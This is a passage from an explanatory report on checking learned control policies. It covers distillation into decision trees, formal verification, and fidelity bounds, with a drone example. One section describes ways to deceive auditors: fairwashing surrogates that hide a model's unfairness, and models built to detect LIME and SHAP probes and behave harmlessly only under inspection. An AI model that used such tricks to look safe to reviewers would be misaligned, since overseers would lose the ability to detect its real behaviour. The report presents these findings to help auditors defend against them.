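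All of these guarantees depend on the model of the environment. If high wind has a 10 percent chance of dropping in each interval instead of 20 percent, the drone lands on the spot in 5 of every 22 flights instead of 5 of every 32. Both figures are exact, but the software can't determine which one applies to the bridge. The battery certificate fails if a headwind makes the flight home use more charge than the model allows. For controllers that use a camera, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes earlier proofs that replaced the real images with the output of a generative model. Such a proof covers only the images that this model can produce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists accurate and useful models of the environment among the current challenges for verification, along with scale and the limited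 range of properties that specifications can express.

A specification can also omit something important. The drone satisfies "never inspect or hover with a low battery" in every state, but it still waits in the wind until the battery runs low. In the sepsis study, the survival calculation didn't show that the policy relied on past doses. Gross found this by examining what the network responded to. Once someone has noticed such a problem, a specification for it is often easy to write, but the verifier doesn't generate one.

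A reader may notice a fault that nobody thought to specify. Suppose a small policy tree for the drone contains a branch that lands it on the spot whenever it faces exactly north. No sensible specification would mention north, but a reviewer who saw the branch would question it. A verifier could also find the fault if the specifications included "never land over water", because it would search every heading. Whoever writes the specifications has to name the harm in advance but doesn't have to guess its cause. A reader doesn't have to do either, but may miss the fault, as people often did in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag study.

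The two kinds of check can support each other. A reviewer who finds an odd branch in a readable approximation of the network can write a specification that rules it out, and a verifier can then check the network itself in every state the specification covers. If the network fails that check and retraining doesn't fix the problem, a shield can enforce the specification while the machine runs.

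## How is a learned policy turned into a decision tree?

Distillation is the usual way to make a readable approximation of a network. The network, called the *teacher*, supplies actions for many states, and an algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples. Examples are easy to generate because the teacher can give an action for any state. Choosing the states is harder, because a tree small enough to read often can't match the teacher in all of them.

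### Why plain imitation fails

The obvious method is to run the learned policy, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree to the records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries every question of the form "is this feature below this threshold?" and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It then repeats this on each side of the split.

Suppose the resulting tree matches the bridge drone's network except that, in calm air, it mistakenly keeps inspecting when the battery is low. The network always flies home at that point, so its flights never reach a state with both a low battery and a lost link. The tree's flights can, because the link may drop while the drone is still inspecting. The records contain nothing about such states, so the tree's action there depends only on where its questions happened to divide the data.

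Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly such errors can build up. If a copy disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, it can make an average of up to *H*²ε mistakes in a run of *H* decisions. *H* is squared because the first mistake can come at any of the *H* decisions and can lead to mistakes in all the later ones. With *H* = 100 and ε = 0.001, a tree would average 0.1 mistakes per run if its mistakes didn't affect later decisions, and about 4.9 if every decision after the first mistake were also wrong. The general upper limit is 10.

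### Letting the copy choose the states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first round is plain imitation. In the second, the developer runs the copy instead of the teacher and records each state the copy reaches, along with the action the teacher would have taken there. The developer then adds these records to the earlier ones and trains a new copy on all of them. After repeating this for many rounds, the developer keeps the copy that did best in validation.

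With the faulty tree, the drone would keep inspecting on a low battery and eventually lose the link. The teacher labels both states "return", so the next tree has examples of the original mistake and of the situation it led to. Developers can also let the teacher make some of the decisions in early rounds, because a poor first copy may reach states that a better one would never visit.

DAgger's guarantee depends on *u*, the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now be the error rate of the best available copy on the collected states. With enough rounds, the expected cost of a run exceeds the teacher's by at most *uH*ε plus a constant. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to *H* instead of its square. But if a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large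 as *H*, and this bound is no better than the one for plain imitation. If the tree is too small to copy the teacher, ε also stays high, however many rounds the developer runs.

### High agreement and poor results

*Fidelity* is the share of sampled states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action, so it depends on where the sample comes from. If one manufacturer's drone network served as a surrogate for the other's, its fidelity would be 100 percent on states sampled from test flights, because the two networks agree in all six reachable states. On an even sample of all eight states, it would be 87.5 percent, because they disagree in one.

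A surrogate can also have high fidelity and perform badly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with an example that resembles a corridor. A robot starts in the middle and has 30 moves. A side door near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The teacher walks left and turns in at the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere in the corridor except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A developer choosing by fidelity would still prefer it to a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns 29.5.

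### How VIPER weights mistakes

Bastani and colleagues therefore built a version of DAgger, called VIPER, that takes into account how much each mistake would cost. Many training methods produce a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher from then on. *V*(*s*) is the total reward for following the teacher from the start. VIPER gives each state the weight

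*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), with the minimum taken over all actions *a*.

This is the loss from taking the worst possible action once. The table shows the calculation for two of the drone's states, using invented rewards.

| State | Inspect | Hover | Return | Land | *V*(*s*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wind only | 95 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 100 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Low battery only | 0 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 |

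Suppose the dataset has 900 records of the windy state and 100 of the low-battery state, and a tree is too small to get both right. Ordinary fitting favours the windy state, which accounts for 90 percent of the records. VIPER gives each windy record a weight of 10 and each low-battery record a weight of 100. The totals are then 900 × 10 = 9,000 for the windy state and 100 × 100 = 10,000 for the low-battery state, so fitting favours the low-battery state.

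The whole algorithm has six steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy *M* times, and record each state it visits with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these records to the dataset.
4. Draw a new sample from the dataset, choosing each record with a probability proportional to its state's weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, and make this tree the current policy.
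6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are *N* trees, then keep the one that does best in validation.

Step 4 is VIPER's addition to DAgger. If the teacher has no *Q* function but gives a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability instead.

The weight depends on the worst action, which may not be the one the tree would take. If one action is disastrous and the other three are equally good, the state gets a high weight, so training heavily penalizes any departure from the teacher's choice, even though two of the alternatives would do no harm.

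In theory, weighting removes the factor *u* from DAgger's bound, so the copy's performance shortfall can stay proportional to *H* even when some mistakes are irreversible, provided the copy is accurate in the states where those mistakes can happen. But the proof requires a type of loss function that decision trees don't have, so VIPER uses the procedure as a heuristic, and its trees have no performance guarantee.

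### How large the trees are

The main test was the Atari game Pong, in which a perfect score is 21. The teacher network played from the screen image, while the tree received numbers describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that averaged a perfect score over 50 games. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

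| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Even with VIPER, the last point took six times as many nodes as the first 20. At a minute per leaf, a reviewer could read the 127-node tree in about an hour, so the developer may have to decide whether the last point is worth the extra reading.

The trees for other tasks were very different sizes. In cart-pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with three nodes was enough for a perfect score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. That tree's 4,879 leaves are too many for anyone to usefully read one by one.

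Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easy to verify. For each of five Pong states, they calculated in under 2.9 seconds how far the state could change before the 769-node tree chose a different action. For a comparable network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### A perfect score and a hidden fault

They also tried to prove that a tree would never lose. Since they had no exact model of Atari Pong's motion, they wrote a simpler version of the game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces around a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit-long paddle along the bottom. The teacher lasted the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test games. So did the tree that VIPER extracted from it, which had only 31 nodes.

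A game can go on forever, so the researchers reduced the proof to a finite one. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the field always gets back there within 40 steps, whatever its position and speed, the player never loses. Because the tree and the ball's motion both follow linear formulas within each region of the state space, the researchers could write the 40-step claim as linear inequalities and use the Z3 solver to search for a counterexample.

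The solver found a fault that 50 perfect games had not revealed, even though the tree had just 16 leaves. When the ball started near the edge of the field, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. As with the drone shuttling in and out from behind the bridge pier, the moves were wrong only as a sequence.

The researchers examined the solver's example and found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. They added one node at the top of the tree to give a safer action there, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

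The original network did not fail in the case the solver found, so the distillation had introduced this fault. The researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults, and the proof for the repaired tree does not rule them out.

Their proof for cart-pole was more limited, covering only the first ten steps and using a simplified, linear model of the motion. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed. Of the 21 trees, 20 also failed in actual runs, so imprecision in the verifier can't explain those 20 results. One tree had a nearly perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure in that tree.

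### Training the tree itself

A developer can avoid copying errors by directly training the tree that will be deployed. This is difficult with gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes small adjustments by following the slope of the results. A small change to a tree's threshold has no effect unless it sends a state to a different leaf, so there is usually no slope to follow. Some earlier methods trained a "soft" tree, which blends the actions of several branches, and then converted it to an ordinary tree, which could perform much worse.

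*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which keeps the tree's thresholds sharp whenever it chooses an action and treats them as smooth slopes only when calculating the next adjustment. A neural network helps judge the actions during training but is not part of the finished policy. Training can be unstable because changing a question near the top of a tree can redirect many states at once, so SYMPOL collects more experience before each adjustment as training goes on.

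*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL earned much higher rewards than other tree-learning methods on several standard control tasks, especially a simulated moon lander. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes across the standard control tasks. SYMPOL optimises the tree itself during training, so a reviewer reads the trained policy without any conversion. This does not guarantee that the policy is good or safe.

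König and colleagues added a verifier to the training of SYMPOL trees. Each question in these trees tests one feature, so it splits a box-shaped set of states into smaller boxes, and all the states in a small box lead to the same action. This makes it easier for the verifier to compute the reachable states step by step. If a box leaves the safe region, the program traces it back to an earlier point where a different action might have helped. It then starts half of the next training runs from that point and verifies the new tree.

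In the task of driving a weak car out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees was guaranteed to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. The retraining loop, which uses starting points from the verifier, produced a tree proven to do so in 53 of 60 attempts. Without those starting points, it succeeded in 46. Results for cart-pole were weaker. The average number of steps proven safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree was proven safe for the full 200, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Each retrained tree that the program accepts has its own verification result.

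### The best possible small tree

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents OMDT, a program that finds the best tree of a fixed size by solving a single optimisation problem. The problem has a yes/no variable for each test a node could use and each action a leaf could give, and a numeric variable for how often the policy would take each action in each state. Constraints tie these frequencies to the tree and to the transition probabilities, and a solver searches for the combination with the highest expected reward. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no tree of that size does better in the model.

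The experiments used trees with at most seven questions and eight leaves on 13 small tasks, which had between 16 and 2,424 states. The solver proved its tree optimal within that size limit on seven tasks in under two hours. On eight tasks, the tree came close to the best policy with no size limit.

Imitating a teacher can work badly when the tree has to be small, as the comparison with VIPER shows. In one task, the player must cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares without falling into a hole, while the ice sometimes sends the player sideways. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But its tree was too simple to follow the teacher's route and never reached that side.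 With fewer leaves left for the squares it did reach, it steered the player into holes.

OMDT scales poorly. On the largest task, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, it had reached only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80 in about 20 seconds. OMDT also requires the full transition probabilities, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator.

### Exact copies and copies with a limited loss

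For a system with a finite model, software can often compute a policy as a table without training a network. The tool dtControl turns such a table into a tree that gives the same action in every state, so any property of the table's behaviour also holds for the tree. A developer could convert a network the same way if the system had few enough states to query the network in each one. But exact copies can be large. In a robot navigation task with 125 states, dtControl's tree had 68 questions, while Vos and Verwer found a tree with seven that performed equally well.

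*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, July 2026) presents a version of dtControl that trades a limited amount of performance for a smaller tree. The user chooses a permitted loss, ε, and the tool guarantees that the tree's expected result from the starting state is within ε of the best possible. The tool leaves out states that the policy never reaches, states where every action is equally good, and states where even the worst choices would worsen the expected result by less than ε. It then tries removing nodes one at a time, uses the model to calculate the exact effect of each removal, and stops when any further removal would push the loss above ε.

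In one example, a robot on a sloping grid has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. It has a 10 percent chance of sliding south whatever direction it chooses. An exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 with no loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, along it to the right, and then down.

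With a permitted loss of 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmark problems, which include communication protocols and other computing systems. Eighteen of these trees had a single node, meaning "take this action if it is available, and otherwise choose at random". For one protocol that controls access to a shared resource, the exact tree had 171,373 nodes and the new tree had a single node, because almost none of the choices affected the result.

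Kinská and colleagues compared their new tool with two others that search for small trees. One, dtPaynt, looks for the shallowest tree that works, but solved only 15 of the 38 problems within 20 minutes. The other, dtNESt, repeatedly replaces parts of a dtControl tree with smaller ones found by dtPaynt. It solved nearly all the problems, but where both tools produced a result, its trees were never smaller than the new tool's best ones.

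An approver should check what the guarantee measures. If it measures the probability that a drone gets home, a permitted loss of 0.01 allows one more lost drone in every 100 flights. The guarantee also applies only from the model's starting state, so the tool could ignore the bridge drone's two unreachable states. If a real flight reached one of them, the drone would follow an action that nobody had chosen for that state.

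### Pruning by trial

Without a model, a developer can still shorten a distilled tree by removing branches and testing the result. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Its most successful method counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least-used ones, and runs the policy again. If the reward drops too far, it puts the batch back, splits it in half, and tries removing each half. The program records every accepted change, so a reviewer can see how each one affected the reward.

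This reduced a cart-pole tree to six leaves without hurting its performance. On the moon lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned an average reward of 236.5, one with 126 leaves earned 163.5, and one with 32 earned 206.4. The rewards varied so much between runs that the differences are hard to interpret.

Removing the least-used branches first is a questionable rule for safety. In the drone's tree, the branch for landing when the battery is low and the wind is high is one of the rarest and one of the most important. The reward check protects it only if those conditions occur often enough in the trial runs for its removal to noticeably lower the average reward. The dtControl tool's pruning doesn't depend on which events occur in trial runs, because it calculates the effect of each removal from the model, including rare events.

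### Regions, rules and programs

A leaf in a decision tree usually gives a fixed action, so steering smoothly in proportion to an error takes many leaves. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) instead divides the state space into regions around central points, called a Voronoi partition, and gives each region a linear formula for the action. The controller applies the formula for the central point nearest to the current state.

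The algorithm starts with one region and fits its formula to the teacher's actions. It then uses the teacher's *Q* function to find states where the formula's action has a low value and places new central points among them. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Regions | Reward with regions | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal while avoiding a pit | 3.6 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
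| Driving a car out of a valley | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Landing on the moon | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Walking on two legs | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

Placing new points at random gave similar rewards on the first three tasks but needed two to three times as many regions. Unlike VIPER, the algorithm adds regions based on how low the value is, without comparing it to what the teacher would have achieved. It may therefore add regions where every action leads to a poor result.

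In one run on the valley task, three regions were enough, and the researchers could explain what each formula did as the car rolled back to gain speed and then climbed out. The walking task needed over 100 regions and has 24 variables, so a reader would struggle even to identify the boundaries between regions. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries may be too complex to give any insight. The method also has no formal guarantee.

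Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, build a network whose units behave approximately like "and" and "or". After training, their program removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to 6 or −6, checking that the policy still behaves as before. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, each unit then translates directly into a logical rule. A person can also edit the rules and load them back into the network. The rules closely approximate the originally trained network and match the rounded version, which a developer can deploy instead.

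A language model can also write a policy as a program from a description of the task, without a teacher. The drone's four-line program is a simple example of what it might produce. Fidelity does not apply, because there is no original policy to compare the program with, and the method does not guarantee that the program is short or correct. Its comments and variable names can also mislead a reviewer. A variable called "battery_low" looks reassuring even if the code compares the charge with the wrong threshold. But the program the reviewer reads can be the one that runs, and if it consists only of thresholds and linear formulas, a solver can check it the same way as the toy Pong tree.

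## What if the tree is approved but the network is deployed?

Developers sometimes distil the network into a tree only for the review. The safety board reads or verifies the tree and approves it, and the developer then installs the original network. The board's findings about the tree apply to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

### How disagreements add up over a run

Suppose the tree and the network each fly the drone from the same starting state, with the same gusts and radio faults at the same moments. As long as they choose the same actions, the two flights are identical. So if the network's flight fails, either the tree's flight fails too or the two chose different actions at some point.

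Let ε be the share of the network's visited states in which the tree would choose a different action. A flight of *H* decisions contains *H*ε disagreements on average, and the probability of at least one cannot be higher than this average. Therefore:

network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + *H*ε

The bound on imitation errors contained *H* squared because it counted every mistake in a run. Here a flight either fails or doesn't, so *H* appears only once. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a general version for rewards and cites a three-state example by Ross and Bagnell in which the loss grows this fast.

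Their own analysis uses the share of runs that contain at least one disagreement, which can replace *H*ε in the bound. With a fidelity of 99.9 percent and 100 decisions per run, *H*ε is 0.1. If the disagreements come ten at a time, only one run in 100 contains any, and the bound on the network's added risk falls from 10 percentage points to 1.

Foster and colleagues also prove that this share is the same whichever of the two policies runs. A test team could fly the drone with the approved tree, record what the network would have done in each state, and bound the network's failure rate without letting it fly. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 flights without a disagreement would put the share below about 1 percent. But if the network can fly safely, for instance in a simulator, it is better to count its failures directly. When the tree never fails, every failed network flight contains a disagreement,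 so failures can't outnumber flights with disagreements and will usually be far fewer.

Because fidelity depends on the sample, the figure used in the bound has to come from states that one of the two policies visits.

### Verified trees for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied this kind of review to networks that coordinate a team of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange coded messages, and have 200 steps to reach three targets. The researchers fitted a tree to each drone's network, using 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees matched the networks in 78.2 percent of held-out decisions when they used only raw sensor readings, and in 97.9 percent when the researchers added hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

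They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events. For a team of five drones, PRISM calculated a 0.3 percent probability of a collision, below the limit of 1 percent. The trees met all five safety limits and 16 of the 18 requirements overall.

For the networks, the bound on the collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal call the bound "vacuous" for these numbers, since no probability can exceed 1. The 4.2 is essentially the average number of disagreements per drone in a full-length run. If disagreements occurred independently, only 1.4 percent of such runs would contain none.

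Keeping the total under 1 percent requires *H*ε to be at most 0.7 percent, which means a fidelity of about 99.9965 percent, or one disagreement in roughly 29,000 decisions. The researchers checked fidelity on 20,000 decisions. Even a perfect score would only show that ε is below about 0.015 percent, which could still add up to about 3 percentage points over 200 steps. The fidelity figure also applies to each drone separately, but the team behaves as the trees would only while every drone agrees with its own tree, so the required fidelity rises to 99.9993 percent for five drones.

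### What the simulations contributed

Because the bound was not useful, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks directly for 10,000 simulated episodes. They report the comparison for six of the 18 requirements, including three of the five safety requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Trees (calculated) | Networks (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
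| Drones keep their minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team reaches at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team reaches all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate to reach a target | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks' collision rate has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, so it is clearly below the limit under the simulated conditions. This conclusion comes from 10,000 test episodes and does not depend on the trees, so the assurance for the networks is limited to the conditions tested. Every episode began with the drones at random positions, and the researchers warn that clustered or deliberately awkward starts could be less safe. They point out that a user can verify the trees again for other starting positions without repeating the distillation, but the user would still have to simulate the networks from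 those positions.

The researchers also looked at where trees and networks disagreed. The drone had at least three others within radio range in 68 percent of cases, but another drone was within two squares in only 7 percent. They think this explains why the collision figures are so close. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the bound hold. Each drone still has about 0.3 disagreements per run with another drone that close (7 percent of 4.2), and a different turn far from the other drones can lead to a collision later.

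The collision figure for the trees is also an estimate. A model of the whole team would be too large, so the researchers calculated the probability of a collision for each pair of drones and added the results. If the figures for the pairs are right, the sum cannot understate the team's risk. But those figures depend on how the remaining drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

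A team of seven has 21 pairs, and their total was 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points in total. With that error, the total would be 2.09 percent, although they write that it stays "well below the 1% safety threshold". To stay within the limit, the error could be at most 0.028 points per pair.

The allowance of 0.08 may be too pessimistic, since it is almost twice the highest collision probability for any pair. It comes from a check in which halving the simulated data moved the collision figure by 0.08 points. If that figure was for the whole team, there was no need to multiply it by 21. But one check can't establish a worst case. A simulation is again the better evidence, and it gave a collision rate of 0.38 percent for seven drones.

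Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that their bounds are guaranteed. They suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with confidence intervals, which they expect would raise the five-drone figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent. That would make the result for the trees more reliable, but it would leave only 0.2 percentage points for disagreements. The networks would then need a fidelity of 99.999 percent, even before counting the drones separately.

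### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to reviewing any complex model through a simpler surrogate. She argues that a perfect surrogate would make the original unnecessary, so a surrogate used alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the original 10 percent of the time and a reviewer can't tell when, the reviewer has no good reason to trust either model.

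Perfect agreement is possible for some small networks. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks into exactly equivalent trees. This made verification up to 21 times faster for driving a car out of a valley and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. An exact copy has an ε of zero, but it can be far too big to read, as some of dtControl's exact trees were. Rudin's argument still applies to surrogates simple enough for a person to understand.

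Rudin also points out that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its predictions, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other features that are correlated with race. She would call such a formula a summary of the predictions, not an explanation. The same can happen with policies. A tree distilled from a power-grid controller relied on different features from the controller itself.

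The *H*ε bound depends only on actions, so a board that only wants to know how often the drone will crash under familiar conditions doesn't need the reasons for those actions, but the reasons matter when conditions change. Suppose that in every recorded flight, the radio link drops exactly when the drone is under the bridge deck. If the network sends the drone home when the link drops, and the tree sends it home when it is under the deck, they will choose the same action in every recorded state. The first time the link drops in open air, only the network will send the drone home.

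### Surrogates that misled reviewers

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead, using two features that always have the same value, as in the bridge example. To test how people react to such surrogates, they asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored both facts the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates, then asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

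| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The researchers had warned everyone that the surrogates showed correlations, not causes. Of six other students who could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

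A dishonest company could automate the search for a flattering surrogate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates many short lists of rules and favours those that agree with the original model and treat two groups equally. The paper measures unfairness as the difference between the groups' shares of favourable predictions. For a model that predicts high incomes, the difference between men and women was 0.13, and the program found a surrogate with 90.8 percent fidelity and a difference of 0.058. For a model that predicts reoffending, the surrogate lowered the difference from 0.17 to 0.080, but its fidelity was only 74.8 percent, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

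However, a surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide a model's unfairness. In a follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues produced surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the original models and still had more than 90 percent fidelity on three of four datasets. Fidelity stayed about as high for people the surrogate had not been fitted to, and even for other models, so an auditor can't expect a fresh sample to reveal the fairwashing. The researchers suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with similar fidelity. An auditor can also check whether a surrogate is much less accurate for one group than for another. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference between groups is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate, and that fairwashing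 "cannot be completely eliminated in general".

A developer can accidentally produce a tree that makes the network look better than it is. VIPER keeps the tree that performs best, and that tree may behave better than the network in the states that worry a safety board.

A developer can also build the original model so that the method used to explain it gives a misleading explanation. LIME and SHAP are popular tools that explain a single decision by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple formula to them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that the altered inputs look unlike real data. They built models that decide purely by race or gender for real people but switch to a harmless feature when an input looks altered.

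On two crime-related datasets, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every held-out case, and on a credit dataset it did so in 91 percent of cases. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, working in 84 to 100 percent of cases with one harmless feature and 67 to 71 percent with two. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The same attack could work with a policy network if the states in the distillation data were easy to tell apart from those in real use.

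Some philosophers and computer scientists think the critics go too far. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single decisions can reveal details that an overall description misses, and that human experts are also prone to confirmation bias. It recommends testing such explanations and stating their limits instead of giving them up. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also defends their value after reviewing the objections, including that these explanations give doctors only "ersatz" understanding and can make biases harder to detect. These replies are convincing for someone who uses a surrogate to investigate a model, but they don't give a safety board grounds to approve a network because its surrogate looks safe, since testing the explanation means comparing it with the network.

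### When a surrogate still helps

A surrogate is much more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a reviewer notices a bad branch in the tree and the network makes the same mistake, the fault is real even if the tree's fidelity is low. If the network doesn't make the mistake, as with the missed ball in toy Pong, the reviewer has lost only a little time.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) automates this search. Its program finds a leaf where the tree predicts that the system will break its specification and collects the conditions on the path to that leaf. It then simulates the real system with random inputs that meet those conditions. The program counts only violations that occur in these simulations, and it can use the results to retrain the tree. Reviewers of large trees can also start from the dangerous leaves. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about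 1,800 leaves per drone. Reading them at one minute per leaf would take about 30 hours, but the parts that lead to likely collisions have only 8 to 15 nodes.

The surrogate can help testers choose tests even if people can't read it. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records from a policy's training to train a network that imitates both the policy and its surroundings. For each possible starting situation, the network predicts several runs and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The testers then run the real policy only in the situations with the highest estimates. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version found 29 percent more new failures than the strongest competing method in a parking task, 22 percent more for a humanoid robot and 79 percent more for a self-driving car.

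Those training records came from earlier versions of the policy. When Xu and colleagues repeated 4,547 of the parking situations with the final version, 91 had a different outcome, including 20 that changed from success to failure. Such errors would be serious for a board that relied on the surrogate's predictions, but for testers they mean only some wasted runs and missed failures, because testers run the real policy to determine whether each test is a failure.

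The developer can also deploy the surrogate itself, which removes *H*ε from the argument. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, distil a network into a simpler policy along with a simplified model of its environment, and then verify the policy in that model. Their guarantee applies to the real environment when the simpler policy is in control. It limits the average difference between the real environment and the model to

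(reward error + γ × transition error) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies the errors by 100, so small errors still add up over a long run. But these are errors in the model of the environment, and the approved policy is the one that runs. In their experiments, the simpler policies matched the originals and sometimes did better.

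A deployed tree still needs verification, since it can score well and still have faults. The repair method of König and colleagues doesn't depend on where a tree came from, so a developer could distil a tree from the network, repair and verify it, then deploy the tree. If that isn't practical, a monitor can compare the tree and the network while the machine runs.

Deploying the tree can also lower performance somewhat. In Farooq and Iqbal's comparison, the drones would reach all three targets in an estimated 43.8 percent of runs if the trees controlled them, compared with 48.2 percent if the networks did.

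## Do readable policies perform as well as neural networks?

A developer can deploy the tree instead of the network if the tree performs as well, but in Farooq and Iqbal's drone simulations it performed somewhat worse. Researchers disagree about how typical such a loss is. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes readable methods as unable to match deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks by trial and error. Rudin thinks that readable methods often perform just as well. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli say in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) that developers in critical settings often choose a simpler policy even though it performs worse.

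### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests. She says that when such data is well prepared, deep networks often do no better than short lists of rules.

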